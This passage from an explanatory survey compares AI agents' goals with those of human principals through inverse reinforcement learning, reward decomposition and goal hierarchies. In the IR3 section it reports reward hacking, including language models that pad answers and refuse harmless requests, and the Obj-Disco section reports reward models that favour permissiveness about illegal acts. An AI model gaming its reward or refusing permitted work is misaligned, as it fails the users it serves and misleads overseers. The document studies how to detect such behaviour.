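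For the parcel robot, weights of zero predict a 50:50 split, with averages of 8.5 for delivery, −3.5 for breakage and −1.5 for battery. The robot's actual averages are lower for delivery and battery and higher for breakage, so the computer lowers the delivery and battery weights and raises the breakage weight. The final weights are about −0.09 for delivery, 0.14 for breakage and −0.03 for battery. They reproduce the 73% exactly, but the negative delivery weight wrongly implies that the robot prefers not to deliver parcels. Only observing other choices or forbidding negative weights would reveal the mistake.

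Ramachandran and Amir's answer is to keep all the candidate reward functions and give each one a probability:

P(R given the actions) ∝ P(R) × the product of P(action given state and R)

P(R) is the prior, the probability the researcher assigned to the reward function R before observing the behaviour. The result is the posterior. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the action's Q-value under the best policy for R and α is another symbol for the rationality parameter.

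Suppose a researcher thinks that D is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and knows that the other weights and α are all 1. A robot with D = 1 takes the long route 73% of the time, and one with D = 2 takes it 12% of the time. After seeing one long trip, the researcher should put the probability of D = 1 at 86%, and after three in a row at 99.6%. However, weights of 0.5, 1 and 2.5 give the long route the same one-point lead as weights of 1, 1 and 1. Observing more trips along these routes would never distinguish the two sets of weights, so their relative probability would stay the same as in the prior. Observing whether the robot accepts the lift would help, because a robot with the first set would decline it 99.8% of the time and one with the second set 73%.

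A wide posterior is therefore useful, because it shows that the data are not enough to settle the question. Ramachandran and Amir also show that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs. When the observed policy is complete and optimal, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards near zero. In simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's. However, the Bayesian method is slow, because testing a candidate reward function requires finding its best policy. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces ValueWalk, an algorithm that avoids solving this planning problem again at each step.

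### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The strongest evidence from humans comes from Ziebart and colleagues, who recorded 25 taxi drivers for 12 weeks. The data covered more than 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. They fitted a weight for each feature using a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

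| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips matched at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann rule for each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The weights were also easy to read because they could be converted into seconds. Each extra road segment counted the same as 1.4 extra seconds. The same method could produce a table of weights for a self-driving taxi, and anyone could compare it with the drivers' table line by line. But the drivers' table describes a pooled group, and its predictions are only modestly better than predicting the fastest route. Good predictions don't guarantee correct weights either, as the parcel robot that seemed to dislike deliveries shows.

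The last two rows of the table differ only in the behavioural model. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths, two of which begin with the same road. Maximum entropy gives each path a probability of one third. The Boltzmann rule applied at each turn, which Ramachandran and Amir also use, gives the two initial roads equal probability, so the separate path gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. If drivers used all three paths equally, a researcher applying the turn-by-turn rule would conclude that the separate path was worth about 0.7 less than the others. Using one rule for the person and the other for the agent could therefore make their goals appear different when they are the same.

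### Turning IRL on language models

Applying IRL to a language model is simpler in one respect. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action, so there is no planning problem to solve. Most of this work studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and then train the language model to score highly on it. A penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier version. If this training succeeds completely,

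P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(reward/β)

where β is now the strength of the penalty. Suppose training raises the probability of one answer from 1% to 4% and leaves another at 2%. The first answer's reward must be higher by β × ln 4, or about 1.4β.

A reward inferred this way describes what training changed. It omits any tendency the model had before training and kept. If a model refused to explain how to build a weapon as often before training as after it, the inferred reward would not favour refusing.

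### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied Bayesian IRL to seven models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models to continue text without being toxic, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt, they collected one continuation from before this training and one from after it. Because they had chosen the true reward, they could check the inferred one against it.

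Their audit has three stages. The first fits a posterior over reward functions, each a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal representation of a text. It uses a Bradley-Terry likelihood, with the later continuation as the winner of every pair. For Llama 3.1 8B, the inferred reward scored the later continuation higher in 77% of pairs. It also gave a randomly chosen toxic text a lower score than a non-toxic one about 92% of the time. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.2 1B were 75% and 83%. When a helpfulness reward model replaced the toxicity classifier, pair accuracy was about 73% for both Llama models.

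The second stage checks how uncertain the posterior is. Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each as the prior for the next. For the 1B model, the log volume of the posterior was −196 with a single round and −897 with five, while pair accuracy barely changed (76.0% and 75.2%). They interpret the shrinkage as a reduction in ambiguity, but exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so shrinkage is informative only if it comes from additional data. They also approximate the posterior with a separate bell curve for each weight, which can't represent a trade-off such as the parcel robot's, where a higher D makes up for a lower E. Approximations of this kind tend to underestimate uncertainty along such trade-offs.

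A practical test of the uncertainty was more convincing. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the affected outputs, where a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 perfect detection. The toxicity classifier alone scored 0.55 to 0.58, the average inferred reward 0.63 to 0.71, and the uncertainty of the reward 0.86 to 0.88. Uncertainty also rose with distance from the training data (correlation 0.989). Much of that correlation follows from the form of the model, because the variance of a weighted sum grows as its inputs get larger.

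In the third stage, the researchers trained the original model again, using the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the 1B model learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. With the rewards from later rounds, its continuations stayed fluent and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. The later rewards are therefore good enough to reproduce the training, but they are not necessarily unique. Their weights also apply to unnamed internal numbers, so they can't be compared with a person's weights on honesty or politeness.

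### IR3

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to provide the names. They first train a separate network to score answers. For each prompt it receives one answer from the model after RLHF and four from the model before it, and it learns scores that make the later model's answer easy to pick out:

P(answer i came from the later model) = exp(score of i) / (sum of exp(score) over all five)

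With one earlier answer instead of four, this becomes the Bradley-Terry formula that the Alignment Auditor uses. Beigi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the scores are fixed except for a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. The scores can therefore show which of two answers to the same prompt the training favoured, but they can't be used to compare answers to different prompts.

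The main tests used Llama 2 7B, five known reward models and 50,000 pairs of answers. The correlation between the inferred and true rankings ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. The researchers then trained the original model on the inferred reward and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the RLHF model.

| Method | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
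| No further training | 18.2% |
| Imitating the RLHF model's answers | 38.5% |
| Training on the inferred reward | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 49.6% |
| Perfect match | 50.0% |

DPO trains the model on pairs of answers without building a separate reward, and it copied the behaviour slightly better than IRL did. The argument for IRL here is that it produces a reward people can break into components.

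Beigi and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. The last step of their reward network is linear, so the reward splits in the same way:

reward ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + c

Each f measures how active a feature is in the answer, and each ω is the fixed amount that the feature adds or subtracts. To find the features behind reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward, the researchers look for those that contribute unusually strongly to known examples of it. GPT-4o then names each feature from the passages that activate it most. In a model that had learned to write at excessive length, 22 features fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padding with lists. In an overcautious model, 19 features covered refusal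 templates, hedging and safety phrases.

Penalising these features during further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that the features affect behaviour. But the diagnosis needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacking, so it works best on problems that someone has already noticed. The vocabulary of features is also extracted from the trained network, and it may not describe a person's goals well.

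### PARED and the case for a few named features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) infers a reward from features chosen in advance. Its method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. A logistic classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to learn to distinguish a demonstrator's answers from those of the model being trained. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer came from the demonstrator.

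The demonstrator in the main experiment was GPT-5.1, which answered each of 2,000 prompts once for an adult and once for a child. The learner was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how often the trained versions beat the original:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 79.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Imitation, then the average of helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8% |
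| Imitation, then PARED | 85.8% |

PARED did much better than a plain average of two of its features, which suggests that the demonstrations contained information about how to combine them. But when Gemma 3 4B was the learner, the plain average reached 75.9% and PARED only 61.8%.

The small vocabulary made one failure easy to diagnose. In a run where the researchers fitted the classifier only once, average answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The classifier came to score the learner's answers as more like the demonstrator's than the demonstrator's own. The coefficients showed that the reward rose with length for both audiences, which explained the failure. Refitting the classifier as the learner changed kept answers near 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%.

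Refitting also limits what we can learn from the reward about the demonstrator's goals. PARED rewards whatever the demonstrator does more of than the learner does at that moment. Wiliński and colleagues show that once the demonstrator and learner match on the averages of the features, their squares and their products, the best classifier has coefficients of zero. A demonstrator who cares a great deal about harmlessness would then appear to put no weight on it. The coefficients are still useful for comparing the demonstrator with the learner, since a zero means that their answers don't differ in that respect.

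### Measuring the principal in the same way

None of these three studies infers a person's reward. Bou and colleagues and Beigi and colleagues compare the inferred reward with a known reward model, which is a good test of the method, but the reward model is only a substitute for a principal. PARED does infer the demonstrator's reward, but despite the paper's title, the demonstrators were GPT-5.1 and, in a second experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2. Ziebart and colleagues studied people but not machines. In principle, IRL can infer the rewards of both people and AI agents, but none of these studies has used it for both.

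A like-for-like comparison would have the person and the agent respond to the same prompts, and would use the same features, prior and behavioural model for both. The baseline needs particular care because a language model has an earlier version to measure against and a person doesn't. Suppose that a person and an agent both give the short answer 80% of the time, and that the agent did so before training too. Measured against its earlier version, the agent has no reward for brevity. Measured against a model that gives short answers half the time, the person has a reward advantage of 1.4 for them (with β = 1). This difference comes entirely from the baselines, and measuring both against the same model removes it.

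PARED comes closest to this design, because it fits separate rewards for adults and children in the same eight features, with the same learner on the other side. In the run with the length problem, the coefficient on length was 2.57 for adults and 3.75 for children, and the coefficient on squared length was 2.75 for adults and 0.88 for children. Leaving aside the products with other features, length adds more to the children's reward up to about 1,300 tokens and more to the adults' reward beyond that. The first coefficient alone would suggest that longer answers matter more for children. Even with shared names and a shared method, a researcher should compare the scores that the two rewards give to actual answers before drawing conclusions from any single coefficient.

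## The view that rewards should be split into named components

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. The people who train an agent often already know its reward function because they wrote it, usually as a sum of terms. In OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2, for example, the reward combined more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth. Ordinary training adds up the terms at every step and gives the agent only the total, so nobody can tell later which term led to a decision. Advocates of reward decomposition would keep the terms separate throughout training, under the names the designers gave them.

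Splitting rewards into named components makes an agent's goals legible by design, in terms that people chose and without a behavioural model. The explanation can also use the same estimates that the agent used to make its choice, unlike many explanations constructed afterwards. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In the game Breakout, these maps seemed to show that agents aim for a tunnel through the bricks. But the highlighting vanished when researchers mirrored the bricks near the tunnel, which counts against that interpretation.

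### Component Q-values

The method relies on the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. If the reward is a weighted sum of components, so is every Q-value:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

Here Q₁(s, a) is the Q-value for the first component alone, and w₁ is the weight on that component. The parcel robot's short route has component values of 10, −6 and −1, each with a weight of 1.

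Keeping the weights outside the Q-values helps to separate goals from beliefs. If the breakage component counts broken parcels and the weight is the penalty for each one, an expected loss of 6 points could appear as a component value of 0.6 with a weight of −10, or as 0.1 with a weight of −60. The principal can then see whether the robot expects many breakages or is strongly averse to them.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed this structure as a way to build a complex agent out of simpler ones. Each subagent has its own reward function and learns its own Q-values, and an arbitrator picks the action whose Q-values have the highest sum. The agent ends up with the best overall policy if each subagent learns from the actions that the whole agent takes (an algorithm called Sarsa), but not if each uses Q-learning, which assumes that the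 action the subagent itself values most highly will come next.

In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) accepted that flaw in return for faster learning. Their architecture (HRA) gave every object in the game Ms. Pac-Man, including each pellet, its own component. It scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier method. The high score doesn't show that the components describe the agent, because in this version each one measured how well a randomly moving Ms. Pac-Man would do at reaching an object. Their sum was still a good guide to action.

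### Three update rules

To explain a decision, the components have to reflect what the agent will really do next. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three ways of learning them. In each, the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r_c for component c, arrives in state s′ and updates its estimate:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q_c(s, a) + α × [r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α controls how much one experience changes the estimate. The methods differ only in a′, the action assumed to come next. HRA uses the best action for component c alone. drSARSA, which follows Russell and Zimdars, uses the action the agent takes next, including any random exploration. drQ uses the action with the highest total across all components.

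Suppose the parcel robot can walk to a junction where the short and long routes begin. During training it picks a route at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes the better one. Without discounting, the three methods value the walk to the junction as follows:

| Method | Delivery | Breakage | Battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 10 | −1 | −1 | 8 |
| drSARSA | 7.15 | −1.25 | −1.95 | 3.95 |
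| drQ | 7 | −1 | −2 | 4 |

HRA arrives at 8 points by combining the short route's delivery points with the long route's low breakage, but no real route is worth 8 points. If a colleague offered to take the parcel and the robot were guaranteed 6 points for handing it over, the robot should accept. With HRA, it would instead walk to the junction and earn 4.

The drSARSA total is close, but it is for a robot that takes the short route one time in twenty, so the breakage figure is too pessimistic once the developers switch exploration off. Exploring less during training would not solve this, because the robot would learn little about the routes it rejects, and explaining why it rejects them requires accurate values for those routes too.

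Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ's values converge to the component values of the optimal policy if the agent stores its values in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace. Summing the drQ updates over all components gives ordinary Q-learning, so the total converges in the usual way. Convergence of the individual components is harder to prove, because a change in one can alter which action is best overall, and that changes the values the others should converge to. The proof shows that after a finite number of updates this no longer prevents them from converging. The guarantee does not apply when a neural network replaces the table.

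Even correct components hold only for the agent's current policy, as MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues point out in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). With the principal's double weight on delivery, the walk to the junction is worth 14 − 1 − 2 = 11. A robot retrained with that weight would take the short route and earn 13. Reweighting the components therefore shows how well the current robot serves the principal, but not how well a retrained one could.

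### Explaining a single choice

A reward difference explanation (RDX) lists the differences between two actions on each component, such as the −3 on delivery, +5 on breakage and −1 on battery for the parcel robot's long route. With ten or more components, a chart of these differences becomes hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which keeps only the reasons that settle the choice.

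Finding the MSX starts with adding up all the disadvantages of the chosen action, which for the long route come to 3 + 1 = 4. The positive part of the MSX is the smallest set of advantages whose total exceeds this sum. Here breakage is enough on its own, since 5 is more than 4. The negative part shows why none of those advantages could be left out. It is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds that of the positive part without its smallest advantage. Here the positive part has only one advantage, so removing it leaves 0. Any single disadvantage exceeds 0, and the rule picks the largest, which is delivery.

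The robot therefore takes the long route because of breakage and despite delivery, and the explanation omits battery use. For the principal, subtracting the long route's rewards from the short route's gives +6 for delivery, −5 for breakage and +1 for battery use. Delivery alone outweighs the disadvantage of 5, so the principal prefers the short route because of delivery and despite breakage. The two explanations show that the robot and the principal disagree about whether delivery or breakage should decide the route.

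A real principal has no component Q-values to print out, though. To make the comparison, someone has to supply the principal's weights or look at the robot's reasons and judge whether breakage should have outweighed the other components. User studies would have to test whether people without technical training can do this from a bar chart.

An RDX also does not show when the predicted rewards would occur. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits each component further by time step. For the parcel robot, this could show whether the predicted breakage would happen on the stairs at the start of the route or at the door at the end.

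### CliffWorld and Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the three methods in CliffWorld, a grid containing cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure. The grid is small enough that they could calculate the true component values. Neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA learned the best route and estimated the component values with almost no error. The HRA agent reached the cell directly below the treasure, then kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended.

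The components explained this behaviour. HRA predicted an additional reward for gold for every move except the one up onto the treasure. Its gold estimate was based on the agent fetching gold from among the cliffs, while its treasure estimate was based on the agent taking the treasure. Moving up ends the episode, so it seemed to forfeit gold that the agent was never going to collect.

The second test, Lunar Lander, is more relevant to comparing goals. The agent controls a spacecraft and gains 100 points for a safe landing or loses 100 for a crash. It also loses points for using fuel and receives shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. These depend on the craft's angle, speed, distance from the landing pad and whether its legs touch the ground. The drQ and drSARSA agents learned to land safely and consistently. Near the pad, where the risk of a crash should matter most, the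 MSX for firing the main engine consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The landing and crash rewards had hardly any influence, and the researchers found the same at other decision points.

So what the designers ultimately wanted differed from what governed the agent's choices, and a record of safe landings would not have revealed the difference. Shaping is not always a problem. Van Seijen and colleagues note that one kind, potential shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. Its rewards add up to the same total whichever action the agent takes, so they cancel out of an RDX. The shaping rewards in Lunar Lander did not cancel, and although the agent landed well in training, its reasons suggest that it might behave differently from a landing-focused agent when a slow approach is not the best way to land safely.

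MacGlashan and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different learning algorithm. They measured a component's influence by how much removing it would change one step of policy improvement. A component can have a large value but little influence if its value is nearly the same for every action. Across ten training runs in Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence, which the researchers thought might mean the agent relied too much on shaping.

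They also showed that acting on such a diagnosis can change behaviour. A simulated two-legged robot learned to stand still early in training, and the components showed that the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward. When the researchers gradually raised the weight on the falling penalty from 0.01 to 1, the robot made significantly more early progress.

Components can also expose plain errors. A component that can only lose points should never have a positive expected total, but Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive values for some of HRA's penalties, errors that an ordinary agent's single total would have hidden. They traced the errors to the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights), which produced small errors that later updates amplified.

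### When nobody has named the components

Designers do not always have a list of reward terms, or they may want to explain an agent that someone has already trained. If they still have the reward code, a language model can help split the reward into components. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model identifies the components and rewrites the code to return a separate reward for each.

*RD2*, by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), splits a reward into components using only the total reward. A network predicts several rewards that must add up to that total. Each prediction uses only part of the state, and training makes these parts as small and as different as possible. In a simple game, the agent gained 2 points for finding treasure and lost 2 for hitting a monster. When both happened at once, the total was 0, but the network predicted 1.92 for one component and −1.84 for the other.

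The network separated rewards less cleanly in Atari games. In Gopher, the player earns 0.15 points for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher. For one catch, the network assigned 0.61 to the gopher component and 0.21 to the one that mostly tracked holes. The network also doesn't name the components, so a person has to look at what activates each one and name it.

Causal state distillation, the method of Lu and colleagues, learns a mask for each reward component that hides the parts of the state irrelevant to it. The researchers then check how often the agent would choose the same action from the masked state as from the full one. The choices matched 84.6% of the time in Gopher, with masks that kept only about a tenth of the information, and 65.8% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man. Lu and colleagues report difficulties in Ms. Pac-Man because the rewards depend on each other. Ghosts, for example,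 are worth points only after Ms. Pac-Man has eaten an energy pill. Many human goals depend on each other in this way, so the problem probably also arises outside games.

### Obj-Disco

Language models present a harder case, because the reward models that developers often train them on give each answer a single score with no named terms. Obj-Disco, which Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, introduced, approximates that score by a weighted sum of objectives written in plain English. It builds the list one objective at a time:

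1. Collect answers to the same prompts from versions of the model saved at different stages of training.
2. Find the prompts where the objectives found so far predict the reward worst.
3. Show those answers to a language model, which proposes new objectives, such as making responses longer.
4. Score answers on each proposal from 0 to 1, again with a language model, and select the proposal that most reduces the prediction error.
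5. Keep it only if other language models score the answers similarly and the average score follows a simple trend over training.

To test the result, Chen and colleagues trained a fresh model on the discovered objectives and divided its average true reward by that of the model trained on the true reward. The ratio was consistently above 90%, both for rewards built from three known objectives and for trained reward models with unknown objectives. However, the ratio can be high even if the fresh model learned little, because it does not subtract what the model scored before training. If a model scored 0.7 before training and 0.8 after training on the true reward, a copy that learned nothing would still get 88%.

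A comparison by people is more informative. They saw an answer from the original trained model and picked the most similar of four alternatives. They chose the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, the best rival method's 27.1% and the untrained model's 20.6%. The objectives therefore capture something the rivals miss, but the lead is modest. In another test, people saw sample answers and picked the objective behind them from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

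The strongest result is that Obj-Disco can find problems nobody was looking for. When Chen and colleagues used it to analyse a public reward model meant to promote helpfulness, it found an undesirable objective in 58.8% of 34 runs. One such objective was being more permissive in discussing illegal or unethical acts. Asking a language model to list all the objectives at once found no undesirable ones. A fixed list of 15 objectives found one in 44.1% of runs, which is not significantly worse than Obj-Disco, but someone had to prepare that list. Three independent runs of Obj-Disco would all miss the problem about 7% of the time, compared with about 41% for a single run.

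### One total, many splits

Van Seijen and colleagues observe that any reward function has infinitely many decompositions. Lin and colleagues show that this is because one can add any function to one component and subtract it from another without changing the total. Doing so can completely change the explanation of the agent's choices without changing the choices themselves.

Suppose the parcel robot's designers decide that a broken parcel does not count as delivered, and so record breakage losses under delivery. The long route now scores 6 for delivery, 0 for breakage and −2 for battery use, and the short one scores 4, 0 and −1. The totals are still 4 and 3, but the RDX is now +2, 0 and −1. The robot still takes the long route, but the explanation is now that it does so because of delivery and despite battery use, with no mention of breakage.

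The new split also obscures how the robot differs from its principal. Under the old split, the principal differed only in giving delivery twice the weight, but now the principal's delivery scores are 13 for the long route and 14 for the short one, and no single weight turns the robot's scores of 6 and 4 into those numbers. Whether two agents differ only in their weights can therefore depend on how the reward is split into components.

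Dividing a component more finely can also change the explanation. If the designers split the long route's 5-point advantage on breakage into 3 points for dropped parcels and 2 for crushed ones, neither part alone outweighs the 4-point disadvantage. The MSX must then include all four reasons, so it is no shorter than the full list.

Obj-Disco provides a real example. In four runs on the same helpfulness reward model, it found these objectives, among others:

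| Run | Largest objective (weight) | Objective related to safety (weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specific and clear practical advice (0.35) | More permissive about illegal or unethical acts (0.08) |
| 2 | Informative, detailed answers (0.71) | More personal or sensitive details (0.11) |
| 3 | Informative, detailed answers (0.33) | Less explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful acts (0.03) |
| 4 | Specific, detailed answers (0.78) | More repetition in refusals or disclaimers (0.03) |

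All four runs found that the reward model favours detail, so that finding is fairly secure. Runs 1 and 3 gave opposite results on illegal acts. Anyone comparing these lists with a person's goals should run the method several times and rely mainly on the results that recur.

A defender can reply that a split is a convention, like the categories in a household budget, and that two parties can compare budgets if they use the same categories. This is a good answer when the designers wrote the components and the principal accepts them, but it is weaker when an algorithm chose the split. RD2 favours components that each depend on few features of the state, which suits treasure and monsters, but a concern such as fairness may depend on almost everything in a situation.

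### Does the agent use the designers' components?

A drQ agent adds up its component values and uses the total to select an action. In other agents, the component values are less closely tied to decisions. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that a policy depends less on the component estimates when training improves it directly from the rewards it earned. Some methods for training language models, including one that Chen and colleagues used, learn no Q-values.

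Even where the components do select the action, their names describe what the designers rewarded, which may not be what the network detects. Lu and colleagues looked at which parts of the screen affected the component for filling holes in Gopher, and found that it responded to the scoreboard. Filling a hole changes the score, so the network was tracking an effect of success. This evidence comes from a saliency map, the kind of tool that misled researchers about Breakout, but the possibility is still serious. The same problem could have arisen with the game-playing agent that learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been. If it had had a component named "coin", that component's value would probably have risen as the agent neared the end, whether or not a coin was there. Someone reading the chart would then have attributed the agent's mistake to a desire for coins.

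A sum of components also lists means alongside ends. In Lunar Lander, a low speed and an upright angle matter only because they help the craft land, but the reward function adds them in the same way as the landing itself. Adjusting the weights would change how much each component counts, but could not show that speed and angle are means to landing.

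## The view that goals should be compared as trees of ends and means

Any flat list of weights, like the one for Lunar Lander, leaves out which items are means to others. Van Roy (2025) notes in *Reward Learning* that chess players care about protecting the queen only insofar as it helps them win, so the right reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Weights fitted to a good player's moves would probably include a large one for keeping the queen. An agent that really had that weight could turn down a checkmate that required losing the queen.

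A goal tree records that keeping the queen is a means to winning, so it also predicts what happens when a means stops being useful. Suppose the parcel robot and its principal put the same weight on saving battery power, so that comparing their lists of weights would show no difference on this point. The robot values saving power as an end, but the principal values it only as a way to avoid delays. If someone installs a charger at every door, the principal stops caring about battery use, while the robot keeps taking slower routes to save power.

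### How people's goals branch

Psychologists often describe human goals as hierarchies. *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit* gives an example with three levels: being healthy at the top, being in good physical shape in the middle, and doing 40 push-ups on Wednesday afternoon at the bottom. The lower goals specify what to do, and the higher ones explain why.

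Goal systems theory, which Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues (2002) set out in *A theory of goal-systems*, is about the links between goals and means. Several means can serve the same goal (equifinality). Push-ups and yoga both keep a person in shape, so two people who share that goal may act differently. One means can also serve several goals (multifinality), as when someone cycles to work for exercise and to save money. Human goals therefore form a network rather than a strict tree, and anyone who draws them as a tree has to list cycling twice or leave out one of the reasons for it. According to *The Effect of Alternative vs. Focal Identity Accessibility*, the more goals a means serves, the weaker its link to each.

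### Asking why and asking how

Researchers can use a laddering interview to find out how one person's goals connect. The technique comes from clinical psychology. *AWOSE*, a paper on ethics in systems engineering, describes how market researchers use it. They ask a customer which features of a product matter, then why each one matters, and keep asking why until the customer can only say that something really matters.

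A principal who starts with the goal of low battery use might explain that it lets the robot finish its round without recharging, that avoiding this stop gets parcels delivered on time, and that some of the parcels contain medicine. Patients getting their medicine is a final end if the principal can give no further reason for wanting it.

Researchers usually interview many people, sort their answers into categories and count how often one category leads to another. They then draw the common links as a hierarchical value map. *Maize variety traits for different needs* used this method to study why Kenyan farmers value particular traits in maize. But merging people's answers can create chains of reasons that nobody gave. Suppose one farmer values early ripening because it brings in money sooner, and another values money because it pays school fees. The map could then show a path from early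 ripening to school fees that neither farmer described. A comparison with a single principal should therefore use that person's own answers.

*A customer value analysis of Taiwan ice cream market* acknowledges that consumers may be unaware of these chains when they buy something, but says that persistent questioning brings them out. However, someone who is repeatedly asked "why?" may also give a reason that played no part in the purchase.

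Hierarchical task analysis works in the opposite direction. John Annett and Keith Duncan developed it in the 1960s to help design industrial training. An analyst starts with an overall goal, such as delivering a parcel, breaks it into the steps needed to achieve it, then breaks down each step in the same way. A plan at each level gives the order of the steps and the conditions for taking them, such as using the lift only if the stairs are blocked. The analyst stops dividing a step when the probability of a mistake, multiplied by the severity of its consequences, is low enough to accept. The analyst takes the top goal as given, whereas laddering can uncover one that the person never stated.

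### Goals as programs

Both methods describe goals in short phrases, and a phrase such as "parcels arrive on time" leaves open what counts as on time. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, instead wrote people's goals as programs that take a record of behaviour and return a score. They asked participants to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and invent a single-player game with a scoring system. After exclusions, they translated the remaining 98 games by hand into a small programming language. Each program describes how to play and how to score, and some also specify how to set up the room or when the game ends. For example, a program might award a point for every ball the player throws from the rug that comes to rest in the bin.

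Because the researchers described all the games in one language, they could count the games' parts. Of 126 distinct structures, the five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while half appeared only once. People seem to build quite unusual goals largely from common parts, which makes a shared vocabulary for comparing goals more plausible.

Davidson and colleagues also built a model that generates games. It learned to give the human games higher scores than randomly corrupted versions of them, then searched for new programs with high scores. A hundred other people rated real and generated games on seven five-point scales. When a generated game was of the same broad type as a real one, its ratings didn't differ significantly from those of real games on any scale. Generated games of types that no participant had created scored about 1.4 points lower than real games on human-likeness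 and 1.0 lower on fun to play. The model was therefore much better at generating the kinds of goals in its data than new kinds.

These programs specify precisely what counts as success, but not why a player wants it. A program for throwing balls into a bin has branches for the ball, the throw and the bin, but none for having fun or impressing a sister. Goals near the top of a person's tree may also be hard to write as programs. Davidson and colleagues give "I want to do well in school" as an example.

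### Task hierarchies in agents

Designers can build a hierarchy into an agent from the start. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, illustrates his method, MAXQ, with a taxi on a small grid that has to fetch a passenger and take them to their destination. The taxi loses 1 point for every action and gains 20 for a successful delivery. The task consists of two subtasks, Get and Put, and both use a third, Navigate. Each subtask has a condition that ends it, a list of the actions and smaller subtasks it can use, and a pseudo-reward that specifies how desirable each way of ending is.

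MAXQ divides the Q-value of choosing a subtask into two parts:

Q(parent, s, subtask) = V(subtask, s) + C(parent, s, subtask)

V is the expected reward during the subtask. C, the completion function, is the expected reward from the end of the subtask to the end of the parent task. If the passenger is three squares from the taxi, fetching them takes three moves and a pickup, so V is −4. If the destination is five squares from the passenger, delivering them takes five moves and a putdown and earns 20 points, so C is 14. The Q-value of Get is therefore 10. Fetching the passenger only loses points in itself, and all of its worth comes from making the delivery possible.

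A flat list lacks this information, but the programmer has to supply the hierarchy, and MAXQ learns only how to carry out each subtask. Extracting the tree from a MAXQ agent therefore mainly recovers the programmer's view of the task.

The learned behaviour can also treat a means as an end. Dietterich shows that each subtask learns the best policy for itself, given the subtasks below it, even though another policy may be better for the whole task. For example, a parcel robot whose subtask is to leave the building might use the nearest door even if another door would make the whole trip shorter.

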